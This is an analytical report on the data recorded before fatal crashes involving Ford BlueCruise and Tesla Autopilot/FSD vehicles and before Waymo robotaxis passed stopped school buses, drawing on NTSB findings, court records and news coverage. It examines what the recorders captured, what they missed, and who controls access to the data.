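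Logs from crashes and alarms alone cannot show how often the detector misses an impaired camera. In the first row of the table, the camera is impaired in only 5 of the 9,806 minutes without an alarm, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 of those minutes at random would probably find one impaired minute or none. It would be more efficient to save images when other evidence suggests poor visibility, such as a weather report, a low sun ahead or a driver who suddenly takes over. A smaller random sample is still needed to find conditions nobody thought to look for.

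## What two Ford vehicles recorded before fatal crashes

Partial automation relies on the driver to step in when it fails, so some cars also point a camera at the driver. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with these cameras hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Both were using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways but requires them to keep watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes. The cars were the same model and ran the same BlueCruise software, but the data they recorded was quite different.

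In San Antonio, Texas, on the evening of 24 February, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10. The Honda's driver died. In Philadelphia, at 3:16 am on 3 March, a Ford hit a Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra's driver had apparently stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius, and both died.

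### Why neither car braked

Two functions in these cars could brake for a vehicle ahead. One was adaptive cruise control, which controls speed for BlueCruise. Ford designed it not to slow down, when traveling above 65 mph, for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving. This was meant to prevent braking for signs and bridges, which can look like stopped vehicles at long range. Both cars were traveling above 65 mph, so their cruise control would not have slowed for the stopped vehicles even if the sensors had detected them early. The owner's manual does not mention this limit.

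The other function, automatic emergency braking, works at any speed above 3 mph but requires high confidence from the combined radar and camera data. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. In practice, avoiding a collision depended on the driver.

The driver monitoring system tracked the driver's eyes with a camera on the steering column. It gave a warning after the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If the driver was looking at the instrument display, the first warning was only visual, and a chime followed three seconds later. A 0.2-second look at the road was enough to restart the count.

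### Five sources of data

Each car had three modules that could save data in a crash. Ford also collected data wirelessly through two programmes, which the NTSB calls Telematic One and Telematic Two.

| Source | When it saves or sends data | Period and sampling rate | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module (contains the EDR) | After a sharp change in acceleration | 5 s before the crash; speed and pedals at 5 Hz, steering at 10 Hz | Speed, pedals, steering, seat belt, emergency braking status |
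| Driver-monitoring module | With BlueCruise on, after airbag module activation, sudden braking by the driver or emergency braking | 5 s before and 1 s after, at 5 Hz; one image 2 s before | Direction of gaze, attention rating, pedals, steering |
| BlueCruise module | After events such as airbag module activation or emergency braking | 2 s before and 3.8 s after, at 5 Hz; six images at 1 Hz | Vehicle ahead, warnings, braking requests, BlueCruise mode |
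| Telematic One | While the car is on an approved BlueCruise highway | Continuous, at 1 Hz; sent periodically | Speed, location, BlueCruise mode, alerts |
| Telematic Two | When the driver-monitoring status changes | One message per change | Time, speed, eyes on or off the road, alerts |

The results differed most for the BlueCruise module, the only one that records what the car detected ahead.

| Source | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
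|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Complete | Complete |
| Driver-monitoring module | Complete | Complete |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing | Recorded, but the last 2.8 s were invalid |
| Telematic One | About 10 minutes, ending 5.5 minutes before the crash | Nothing from the trip |
| Telematic Two | From 25 minutes to 6 seconds before the crash | From 16 minutes to 23 seconds before the crash |

These collisions, in which the Fords lost 55 and 64 km/h, were severe enough to trigger a conventional EDR, unlike the pedestrian collisions in Tempe and San Francisco. Both EDRs showed no braking or evasive steering. They also showed that emergency braking was switched on but that the car never requested it. Ford voluntarily included separate fields for whether the function was on and whether the car requested braking, so investigators can distinguish a driver who turned it off from a system that did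 not respond.

The EDR data did not show whether BlueCruise was on. The driver-monitoring module's data showed this indirectly, because the module saves data only while BlueCruise is engaged. Telematic Two messages also showed which mode the car was in. In the Philadelphia crash, they show that the car entered hands-free mode 86 seconds before impact. But Ford collects Telematic Two data from only a limited number of randomly selected cars, and both of these cars happened to be among them.

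Telematic One should have been the best source for the minutes before each crash. It sends data in batches over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection, so the missing data may never have left the car, although the NTSB does not say why it is missing.

### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The BlueCruise module in the Philadelphia car saved the following data about the vehicle ahead. Emergency braking required a confidence level of 5.

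| Seconds before impact | Ford's speed (mph) | Distance to vehicle ahead | Sideways position | Type | Confidence (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 | 71 m | 4.65 m to the right | Moving | 0 |
| 1.8 | 71.0 | 71 m | 5.05 m to the right | Moving | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 | No vehicle | – | Moving (default) | 0 |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | 15 m | 0.45 m to the left | Stationary | 0 |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | 8 m | 0.75 m to the left | Stationary | 0 |
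| 0 | 72.3 | 0 m | 0.95 m to the left | Stationary | 0 |

The vehicle in the first two rows was probably a Hyundai Genesis whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. Her account and the tyre marks on the road support that identification. It was not the Elantra. The Ford covered about 64 m in its last two seconds, so the Elantra was about that far ahead when the recording began, and the detected vehicle was 7 m beyond it and a lane to the right. The module calculated that the Ford would reach the detected vehicle in 7.3 seconds. Dividing 71 m by 7.3 seconds gives a closing speed of 9.7 m/s, so the detected vehicle was travelling at about 49 mph. This speed is a rough estimate, because the recorded distance stays at 71 m for 0.2 seconds when it should have shrunk by about 2 m.

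For the next six samples, the module reported no vehicle ahead, even though the distance to the Elantra fell from about 51 m to 19 m, well within the module's 150 m range. The type still reads "moving" because the software enters that value by default when it has no vehicle to report. An investigator who did not know this could conclude that the Ford was following moving traffic.

The Elantra appeared in the module's data only 0.4 seconds before impact. The forward camera reported neither a threat nor a blocked view, so the NTSB thinks the radar alone detected it. The car did not brake then because the confidence level was 0, but a lower confidence threshold for braking would have made little difference. Even immediate braking at 1 g from 15 m away would have reduced the impact speed only to about 61 mph. Stopping would have taken just over 50 m, so full braking had to begin about 1.6 seconds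 before impact, when the module was reporting no vehicle.

The confidence level seems to measure confidence that a vehicle is a threat, rather than that it exists. It was also 0 for the Genesis, which the system had tracked well enough to give a position and a speed. The NTSB's table labels it detection confidence, but the analysis refers to low confidence that the Elantra was a threat.

The module also recorded a request for a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, which was too late to help. It records requests but not whether the car carries them out, so nobody knows whether the driver saw or heard a warning.

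### What the Philadelphia recording left open

Investigators could not tell when the Genesis had changed lanes, because it was already a lane away in the first recorded sample. If it had been directly ahead of the Ford until the last moment, it would have hidden the Elantra from the driver and the sensors. With no traffic in between, the shape of the road would have let the driver see the Elantra from at least 160 m away, or about five seconds at 71 mph. The recording misses the first three of those seconds. The airbag and driver-monitoring modules covered all five but store no data about other vehicles.

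Those three seconds affect how much blame the driver deserves. If the Elantra came into view only two seconds before impact, she would have had about 0.4 seconds to react before having to brake fully, which is too little for anyone. The NTSB concludes that she had adequate opportunity to respond, but in its more detailed analysis it says only that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time at the posted limit of 45 mph. The second version fits the evidence better, since her speed was also her responsibility.

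The module also kept data only on the lead vehicle, the one in the Ford's own path, although the car tracks several objects at once. "No vehicle" therefore means only that the software had not selected a lead vehicle. The sensors may have missed the Elantra, or they may have detected it and the software dismissed it as irrelevant. These two faults would need different repairs.

The images were too few and too small to fill the gaps. The module saved one image per second, and the Ford travelled 32 m between them. Each image measured 120 by 160 pixels. If the camera's view was 50 degrees wide, the Elantra would have appeared about five pixels wide at two seconds before impact and ten at one second before. A tail light would have covered roughly one pixel.

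The image from two seconds before impact shows only distant lights or reflectors. The next image shows a vehicle in the left lane and what looks like a person beside it. The vehicle's central brake light was off, but the NTSB could not tell whether its tail lights were on or only reflecting the Ford's headlights. The NTSB still later counts the lights as a cue that should have helped the driver. The driver of a passing Toyota Corolla provides better evidence for this than the image does, because he said he had seen hazard lights on a stopped car.

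The Elantra's EDR confirmed that the car had been stationary for at least five seconds with the engine idling. It also recorded the driver's seat belt as fastened, although other evidence indicated that he was getting out when the Ford hit his car. Police photographs show the belt buckled across an empty seat, so the sensor probably recorded the buckle correctly even though the belt was not around the driver. The Prius recorded nothing because its ignition was off.

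### How the San Antonio driver counted as attentive

In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked back and forth between the road and the central screen, which showed directions to a charging station.

| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s |
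| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five. At a 5 Hz sampling rate, each duration could be off by up to 0.2 seconds, but the pattern is clear. The system still rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning. Each brief look at the road restarted the five-second count.

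A driver who looks this briefly can easily miss a stopped car on a quiet highway. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of road scenes and missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates new cars for safety, has a stricter test for driver monitoring. It adds up repeated glances away from the road and resets the count only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

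Telematic Two extended the history beyond five seconds and showed that the driver had received warnings with a chime 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each came after he had looked away for either five or eight seconds, but the data do not show which. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but this includes time outside that period, because the first warning came at the end of a glance that had begun 34 to 37 seconds before the crash. The recorded data show that he looked away for at least 10 of the last 30 seconds, which is still a long time at 75 mph.

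The driver-monitoring module also saved one image, taken two seconds before impact. The driver's left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open, with his head resting on or near the headrest. The gaze data make it unlikely that he was falling asleep, although the image alone could suggest it. His eyes moved between the screen and the road five times in five seconds, and the system recorded him looking at the screen when the image was taken.

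### What the Philadelphia driver was looking at

In Philadelphia, the gaze data showed the driver looking through the windscreen for the whole five seconds, and the system rated her attentive with high confidence. Without the accompanying image, investigators could have been misled in the other direction, taking this as good evidence that she was watching the road.

The image shows her left hand near the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb wrapped around a dark object that has a straight lower edge. Most of the object is out of frame. It looked like a phone, so NTSB investigators tested how the system would classify someone looking at a phone in that position. They used a stationary car of the same model, matched the camera's view and the driver's posture to the image, and asked a volunteer to look at several marked points.

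When the volunteer looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the system correctly classified him as looking at the instruments. It classified him as looking at the windscreen when he looked at a phone held in the same area, whether upright or sideways. The camera sat below the phone and faced the driver, so it could measure the direction of his gaze but could not detect that the phone was blocking his view.

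The test shows that the Philadelphia driver could have looked at a phone without triggering a warning, but not that she did. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone for other activity. Alcohol could also explain her failure to react. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired. It is reasonable to conclude that she was probably using a phone, but the data cannot separate the effect of phone use from that of alcohol.

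### The recording that failed

The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car should have saved the same kind of data as the one in Philadelphia, but it contained nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of electrical power might have prevented the module from saving the data. The NTSB pointed out that police footage taken after the crash showed the car's hazard lights flashing, so the car still had power.

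The flashing lights do not rule out Ford's explanation. They show only that their own circuit was working when the first police arrived, about seven minutes after the crash. The impact could have damaged the BlueCruise module's power supply or interrupted it briefly. But the driver-monitoring module, which also responds to activation of the airbag module, saved a full second of data after the impact, so at least one other module received a trigger and had enough power to record. To narrow down the cause, investigators would have needed to know whether the BlueCruise module received the trigger, whether its voltage dropped and whether it began to save. The NTSB could not determine why the module failed.

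Without this module, nobody can tell whether the car detected the Honda. The other modules show that it did not request emergency braking. The NTSB infers from this that the system did not detect a hazard, but the Philadelphia car also made no request, even after it detected the Elantra. The San Antonio car may have missed the Honda completely or detected it with too little confidence. The missing data would also have shown whether the car requested a collision warning. The driver told Ford that he did not recall any alerts.

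Investigators used other evidence to fill in some of the missing facts. A driver who had just avoided the Honda did not recall seeing any lights on it, but its hazard lights were flashing when the police arrived. In the laboratory, the NTSB found that the filament in one bulb had stretched, as a hot filament does when jolted, which showed that a brake or parking light was on at impact. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The driver who avoided the Honda estimated that the crash happened 5 to 15 seconds after she changed lanes, so her car was probably not hiding it from the Ford driver. The finding that the Ford driver had enough time to respond is therefore better supported than in the Philadelphia crash, even though the car recorded less.

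### Data that only Ford could read, and data nobody had

Police in both cities downloaded the data from the airbag modules themselves, but Ford had to retrieve and decrypt the data from the other two modules. For the driver-monitoring module, Ford needed a tool from the system's supplier that was not on sale. According to the NTSB, without Ford's help neither its investigators nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. In San Antonio, investigators could not read the module behind the central screen because no commercially available hardware could access it.

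Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, an optional function, adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, and drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph more. No module or telematics programme in Ford's systems recorded whether this function was on or which speed limit the car had detected.

The NTSB infers that the function was off in Philadelphia, because the Ford was travelling at 71 to 72 mph and the function would have allowed no more than 65 mph in a 45 mph zone. This inference assumes that the camera had read the temporary signs. The car's stored map still gave the normal limit of 55 mph, and at that limit the function would have allowed 75 mph. The signs were clearly visible, so the NTSB is probably right, but one recorded number would have settled the question. In San Antonio, the car was only about 5 mph over the limit, so its speed doesn't show whether the function was on.

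### How Ford learned of the crashes

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash 13 days later, when staff who monitor an online forum for Mach-E owners saw a post by the driver. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after 32 days, when the NTSB contacted the company after a Pennsylvania police officer asked the agency whether it had experience with BlueCruise. Ford reported both crashes to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, but the time allowed for reporting starts only when a company learns of a crash.

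Neither Telematic One nor Telematic Two reports airbag deployments to Ford. The cars had 911 Assist, which uses the driver's phone to call the emergency services after a crash. It is off by default, and the San Antonio car made no call. The Philadelphia car began a call about two seconds after the crash but needed several attempts and about seven minutes to complete it. The NTSB could not confirm that the city's emergency services received it.

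Ford received data from 911 Assist about the Philadelphia crash, including the airbag deployment, but not whether BlueCruise was on. Telematic Two showed that the car was in hands-free mode 23 seconds before the crash. The Standing General Order covers systems in use within 30 seconds of a crash, so the two sets of data together would have been enough to identify the crash as reportable. Ford can link telematics data to individual cars, but it had not designed these programmes to find such crashes. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require both automatic notification to manufacturers and recording of partial automation data.

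### Probable causes and Ford's response

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the Ford driver's failure to respond to the Honda because he was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and relied too much on BlueCruise. It also cited the Honda's position in the lane and the inability of the Ford's automation, including emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda as contributing factors. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas limit, which may be why he had stopped there.

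The NTSB concluded that the driver in the Philadelphia crash failed to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by her phone. It also found that she had relied too much on BlueCruise and misused it. It listed her speed as a contributing factor, along with Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limit function properly with BlueCruise.

Noble, in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes*, reported Ford's statement that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, that alcohol was a key factor in the crashes, and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations. The point about alcohol is fair for Philadelphia, but in San Antonio police found no sign that the Ford driver was intoxicated, and the NTSB said only that the Honda driver's drinking might have contributed.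 The claim about equipment is also hard to accept without qualification, because a module failed to record a fatal crash and nobody could explain why.

According to Noble, Ford also said that investigators had not found emergency braking or the speed-limit function to be a factor in either crash. That is difficult to reconcile with the NTSB's contributing factors, which include emergency braking in San Antonio and the poor integration of speed control in Philadelphia. Ford now requires drivers to have emergency braking switched on to use BlueCruise 1.4 or later. This would not have changed the outcome of either crash, because both drivers had left it on.

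At the end of March 2026, NHTSA was still investigating BlueCruise and had identified four more frontal collisions in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Two of those collisions involved Mach-Es equipped with BlueCruise. Prosecutors have charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case did not yet have a trial date.

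## Who was in control in three Tesla crashes

In both Ford crashes, investigators could establish that BlueCruise was on and that nobody braked, but after three fatal Tesla crashes, people disputed who or what had been driving. All three Teslas had partial automation, which requires a human to supervise. In Katy, Texas, the driver blamed the automation, but the car's data showed that he had pressed the accelerator. In Spring, Texas, fire destroyed most of the data. In Key Largo, Florida, Tesla said for more than a year that it had never received the most important recording, although the recording was on its own servers.

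### Katy: a system that was on but not controlling the speed

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off the end of Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street with a 30 mph limit, and crashed into a house. Martha Avila, 76, who was in the front room, died. The driver, who was delivering food, told police that FSD was on. He said he had changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026).

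Four days after the crash, Tesla said its data showed that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and held it down until the collision, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, posted the findings, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. On 15 July, the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), supported Tesla's account, stating that the driver had engaged FSD but had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

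The driver's claim that FSD was on and Tesla's claim that it was not controlling the speed could therefore both be true. In an override, the driver temporarily takes over part of the driving while the system stays on. A driver who presses the accelerator sets the speed, but the system may continue to steer, and it resumes control of the speed when the driver releases the pedal. A disengagement switches the system off, leaving the driver to do all the driving.

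If a log had recorded only "FSD engaged", it would have seemed to confirm the driver's story, while "driver override" alone could mislead readers into thinking that he was also steering. The full headline of Condon's *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (2026), an Associated Press report, makes this second mistake by saying that a human was steering, although the NTSB's findings on the override concern only the accelerator. A log therefore needs separate entries for who is steering and who is controlling the speed, along with the position of the accelerator pedal.

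The pedal position was particularly important in the Katy crash because the software can also command hard acceleration. A faulty pedal sensor could make this reading wrong, but investigators found no mechanical problem with the car, according to court papers described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026).

### What the pedal data left open in Katy

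A fully pressed pedal does not show that the driver was conscious or meant to press it, because someone who passes out can slump with a foot on the accelerator. Doctors found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and tests found no alcohol or street drugs, but these results do not rule out fainting or falling asleep. Police found searches on the driver's phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid". These suggest that he wanted the car to drive faster, but they are weak evidence of what he was doing when the pedal was pressed.

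The steering could be more revealing. According to the court papers, the car rolled through a stop sign when it was supposed to turn left, but the accelerator was pressed and the steering wheel turned right. The NTSB says traffic at the end of Rose Hollow Lane must turn right. The two accounts may describe different junctions, with the car turning right onto Rose Hollow Lane at the first and failing to turn at the second. If so, it matters whether the driver or FSD turned the wheel at the first junction, because an unconscious person is unlikely to steer around a corner. A record of the force on the steering wheel, or footage from the camera inside the car, could show which of them turned it.

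The published findings also don't show what the car detected ahead or whether it tried to warn the driver. The court papers describe about six seconds in which the accelerator pedal went all the way down and the car reached 73 mph. Avila's family has sued Tesla and the driver, alleging that Tesla was grossly negligent and failed to warn that its system was defective. The case may depend on whether a car should accelerate toward a house when the pedal is fully pressed, which can't be determined from the pedal data.

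The NTSB has not determined the probable cause of this crash and says all aspects of it are still under investigation, so The Next Web's conclusion that the NTSB's finding clears FSD is premature. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, and as of mid-July he had a court date of 10 August.

### Spring: reconstructing a crash after a fire

On 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a road near Spring, Texas, hit a tree and burned, killing the owner and his passenger. Local police at first said nobody had been driving. The car had Autopilot, Tesla's older partial automation system, which controls speed with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and steering with Autosteer.

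According to the NTSB (2021), the fire destroyed the car's onboard data storage device and damaged its restraint control module, which usually contains the EDR. The NTSB sent the module to its recorder laboratory and looked for other evidence of who had been driving. Footage from the owner's home security cameras showed him getting into the driver's seat and the passenger into the front passenger seat. The car then pulled slowly onto the road and accelerated out of view.

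The car travelled only about 550 feet (168 m) before leaving the road. The laboratory recovered data from the damaged module, and the NTSB reported in October 2021 that the car's top speed in the last five seconds was 67 mph. Accelerating evenly from rest to that speed over 168 m would take about 11 seconds, which left the owner very little time to change seats.

The module also showed that both front seat belts were fastened and that someone had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8%. A fastened belt does not prove that anyone was wearing it, as the Elantra in Philadelphia showed, but in this crash the video and the pedal data also suggested that someone was in the driver's seat. The NTSB examined damage to the steering wheel as well, because a driver's body can bend the wheel in a frontal collision.

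The NTSB took a similar car to the same road to find out whether Autopilot could have been steering. Investigators could switch on the cruise control, but Autosteer was not available there. This is good evidence that Autopilot was not steering, provided the test car's software and map matched those of the burned car. The test could not show whether cruise control was on in the burned car. Even if it was, the pedal reading means the driver was overriding it.

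In its final report in 2023, the NTSB concluded that the owner was in the driver's seat when the car crashed and moved to the back afterwards. It gave the probable cause as his excessive speed and failure to control the car, due to impairment from alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. The investigators were lucky that the trip was short, that a camera had filmed its start, and that the damaged module was still readable. After a longer drive, the video would have been much weaker evidence of who was in the driver's seat at the end. Fire-resistant storage, which regulators have considered in recent rulemaking, would make recorded data more likely to survive a fire.

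### Key Largo: steering by Autopilot, speed by the driver

On the night of 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S drove through a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him. The driver told police that he had dropped his phone and looked down.

Autopilot was on, and its cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that road. The driver had pressed the accelerator, by no more than 20%, to reach 62 mph while Autopilot continued to steer. Both sides accepted these facts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). A simple "accelerator override" entry would not distinguish this light pressure from the fully pressed pedal in Katy, although the two suggest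 very different behaviour.

Even with detailed data, the two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking. A log therefore also needs to record whether emergency braking is available. The car had displayed a warning that cruise control would not brake, but that was 66 seconds before the crash.

The car's data also helped show how much time was available. The times and decelerations in the table assume a constant 62 mph until braking begins and include no reaction time.

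| Event | Distance ahead | Time to impact | Deceleration needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver could see the junction | At least 305 m | 11 s | 1.3 m/s² |
| Radar detects the Tahoe, according to the plaintiffs | 107 m | 3.9 s | 3.6 m/s² |
| The reconstructed video shows a detected vehicle | 52 m | 1.9 s | 7.4 m/s² |
| Autopilot switches itself off | 46 m | 1.65 s | 8.4 m/s² |
| The reconstructed video shows a detected pedestrian | 35 m | 1.3 s | 10.9 m/s² |

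The driver clearly would have had time to stop if he had been watching the road. Including the radar data strengthens the case against Tesla, because a warning 3.9 seconds before impact could have given him time to look up and brake, whereas one at 1.9 seconds would probably have been too late to prevent the collision. But a radar detection does not show that the software recognised a hazard, since a system can disregard stationary objects, as Ford's cruise control did at high speed.

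Other data showed that in three months of ownership, the driver had accumulated 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched Autopilot on again. A recorder that kept only the last few seconds before the crash would have missed this pattern. Autopilot had also stayed on in an area that a map entry marked as a restricted Autosteer zone. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, found the entry, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025).

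### The recording that Tesla said it did not have

After the airbags deployed, the Model S combined its video, sensor and computer data into a file that Tesla calls a collision snapshot. Tesla can use this file to make an augmented video, which shows what the car detected and what path it planned. The car sent the file to Tesla, whose servers confirmed receipt. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that the car then "unlinked" its own copy, which is standard practice for Teslas. Unlinking a file removes it from the computer's directory, but the contents remain on the chip until new data overwrite them.

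Two months later, a Florida police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and media computer to a Tesla service centre for help reading them. A technician gave him some data and told him it was corrupted. The technician later swore he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. Switching on the computer could have started a software update and overwritten the unlinked file.

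The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. The next table compares Tesla's position with what the plaintiffs eventually obtained. It is based mainly on the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025).

| Data | Tesla's position before the car's computers were inspected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Forward camera video and diagnostic logs | Found and handed over | Tesla added more log data after the inspection |
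| Collision snapshot | The car never sent it | The plaintiffs' experts recovered the whole file and evidence that Tesla had received it |
| Augmented video | Impossible to make without the snapshot | The plaintiffs' experts made one |

The plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what data it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs objected because this could destroy the evidence. He worked instead from a forensic copy of the chip and found the unlinked data within minutes.

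The chip also held the snapshot's file name, its location on Tesla's server and its checksum, a short value calculated from a file's contents. Anyone can recalculate the checksum of a file that a company later produces and compare it with the one the car sent. Thadani and Siddiqui put the crash at 9:14 pm in Florida, or 6:14 pm Pacific time. According to Electrek, Tesla's own logs showed that the file had been on its server since 6:16 pm Pacific time, two minutes after the crash.

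Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. It normally adds each snapshot to an index, unpacks it and distributes the files across its servers. Its staff searched for the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had not sent a snapshot. At the trial, a Tesla software manager said someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but could not explain how or why, according to Law360.

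The manager's testimony seems to conflict with the court's finding that the snapshot had been on Tesla's servers all along. Both could be true if Tesla lost the indexed files but kept the original package. That would also explain why the searches failed, but not who removed the files or why.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had deliberately hidden the recording, and Electrek makes the same accusation. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but that there was not enough evidence to conclude that it had wilfully withheld data or tried to destroy them. She refused to rule automatically for the plaintiffs because they now had the data and three months to prepare for trial, but she ordered Tesla to pay their costs of obtaining and analysing the snapshot.

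### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The driver had settled with the plaintiffs separately.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the driver alone had caused the crash, and that no car in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It also argued that its handling of the data was irrelevant to whether the car was defective, and that the plaintiffs had used a false story of a cover-up to inflame the jury. The argument about the data has some merit, because losing a recording in 2019 cannot have made the car more dangerous on the night of the crash, and one of the plaintiffs' own experts told the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of the supposed cover-up.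 But an expert's opinion is weak evidence of the jury's reasons, and the recovered data also supported the plaintiffs' claim about the car's design.

Bloom rejected Tesla's request in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and includes a brief the Chamber filed in support of Tesla on 9 July. The same day, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, Electrek reported.

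### Should the manufacturer hold the evidence?

There are good practical reasons for manufacturers to hold crash data. A copy on a company's server survives a fire like the one in Spring. The company also knows what each entry means, while outsiders can easily misread entries such as the default "moving" in the Philadelphia Ford. Company engineers can work quickly. In Katy, Tesla published its main finding more than three weeks before the NTSB did, and the NTSB's report confirmed it.

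The Katy crash is less reassuring about what Tesla does when the data reflect badly on it. Tesla had good reason to publish a finding that blamed the driver, and it could choose which part of the log to describe. Covering Katy was largely fair in calling the NTSB's finding independent confirmation, but the data came from a car that Tesla designed, and Tesla is a party to the investigation, a role in which companies usually provide technical help. The security video independently confirms the car's path, but it cannot show who pressed the accelerator.

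After the Key Largo crash, Tesla controlled the only readily accessible copy of the snapshot. When it reported that the file did not exist, neither the police nor the plaintiffs could check its servers. The judge's finding of negligence strengthens the case for independent access. Harsher penalties might be enough to deter companies from hiding files deliberately, but an honest company can also search the wrong index, and outsiders can discover that mistake only if they have another copy or proof that the company received one.

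The manufacturer should therefore help interpret the data, but others should also be able to retrieve them. Outsiders need enough documentation to check the manufacturer's explanation, and the car should keep its own copy of the data after uploading them. That copy takes up storage, and it may contain video of people who never agreed to be filmed, so the rules on who may read it also matter.

Extracting Tesla's data independently has so far required considerable skill. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Koopman says a small memory card behind the dashboard can hold records going back to the day the owner bought the car, but their proprietary format makes them very difficult to extract. He advises lawyers to make sure nobody touches the computer after a serious crash. The hacker who recovered the Key Largo snapshot told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla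 has since tightened its controls, and that he could not extract the data if the same crash happened today.

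## How Waymo vehicles passed stopped school buses

After the Uber, Cruise, Ford and Tesla crashes, investigators knew which seconds of data mattered because there had been a collision. Driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children with red lights flashing and stop arms extended, mainly in Austin, Texas. A stop arm is a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus, and drivers in Texas must stop for it and stay stopped. No collisions were reported, and none of these events would have triggered an EDR.

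Waymo's vehicles use a Level 4 ADS, so nobody on board was responsible for noticing the mistake either.

### How the violations came to light

The first case to attract attention was in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo vehicle approached a stopped school bus from a side street, crossed in front of it near students getting off, and turned left past the stop arm on the far side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October 2025. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, dates the event to 22 September and lists no crashes or injuries.

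Waymo said the bus was blocking the driveway its vehicle was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. This could explain why the vehicle started to move, but it is less convincing as an explanation for the end of the manoeuvre, when the vehicle drove past the stop arm.

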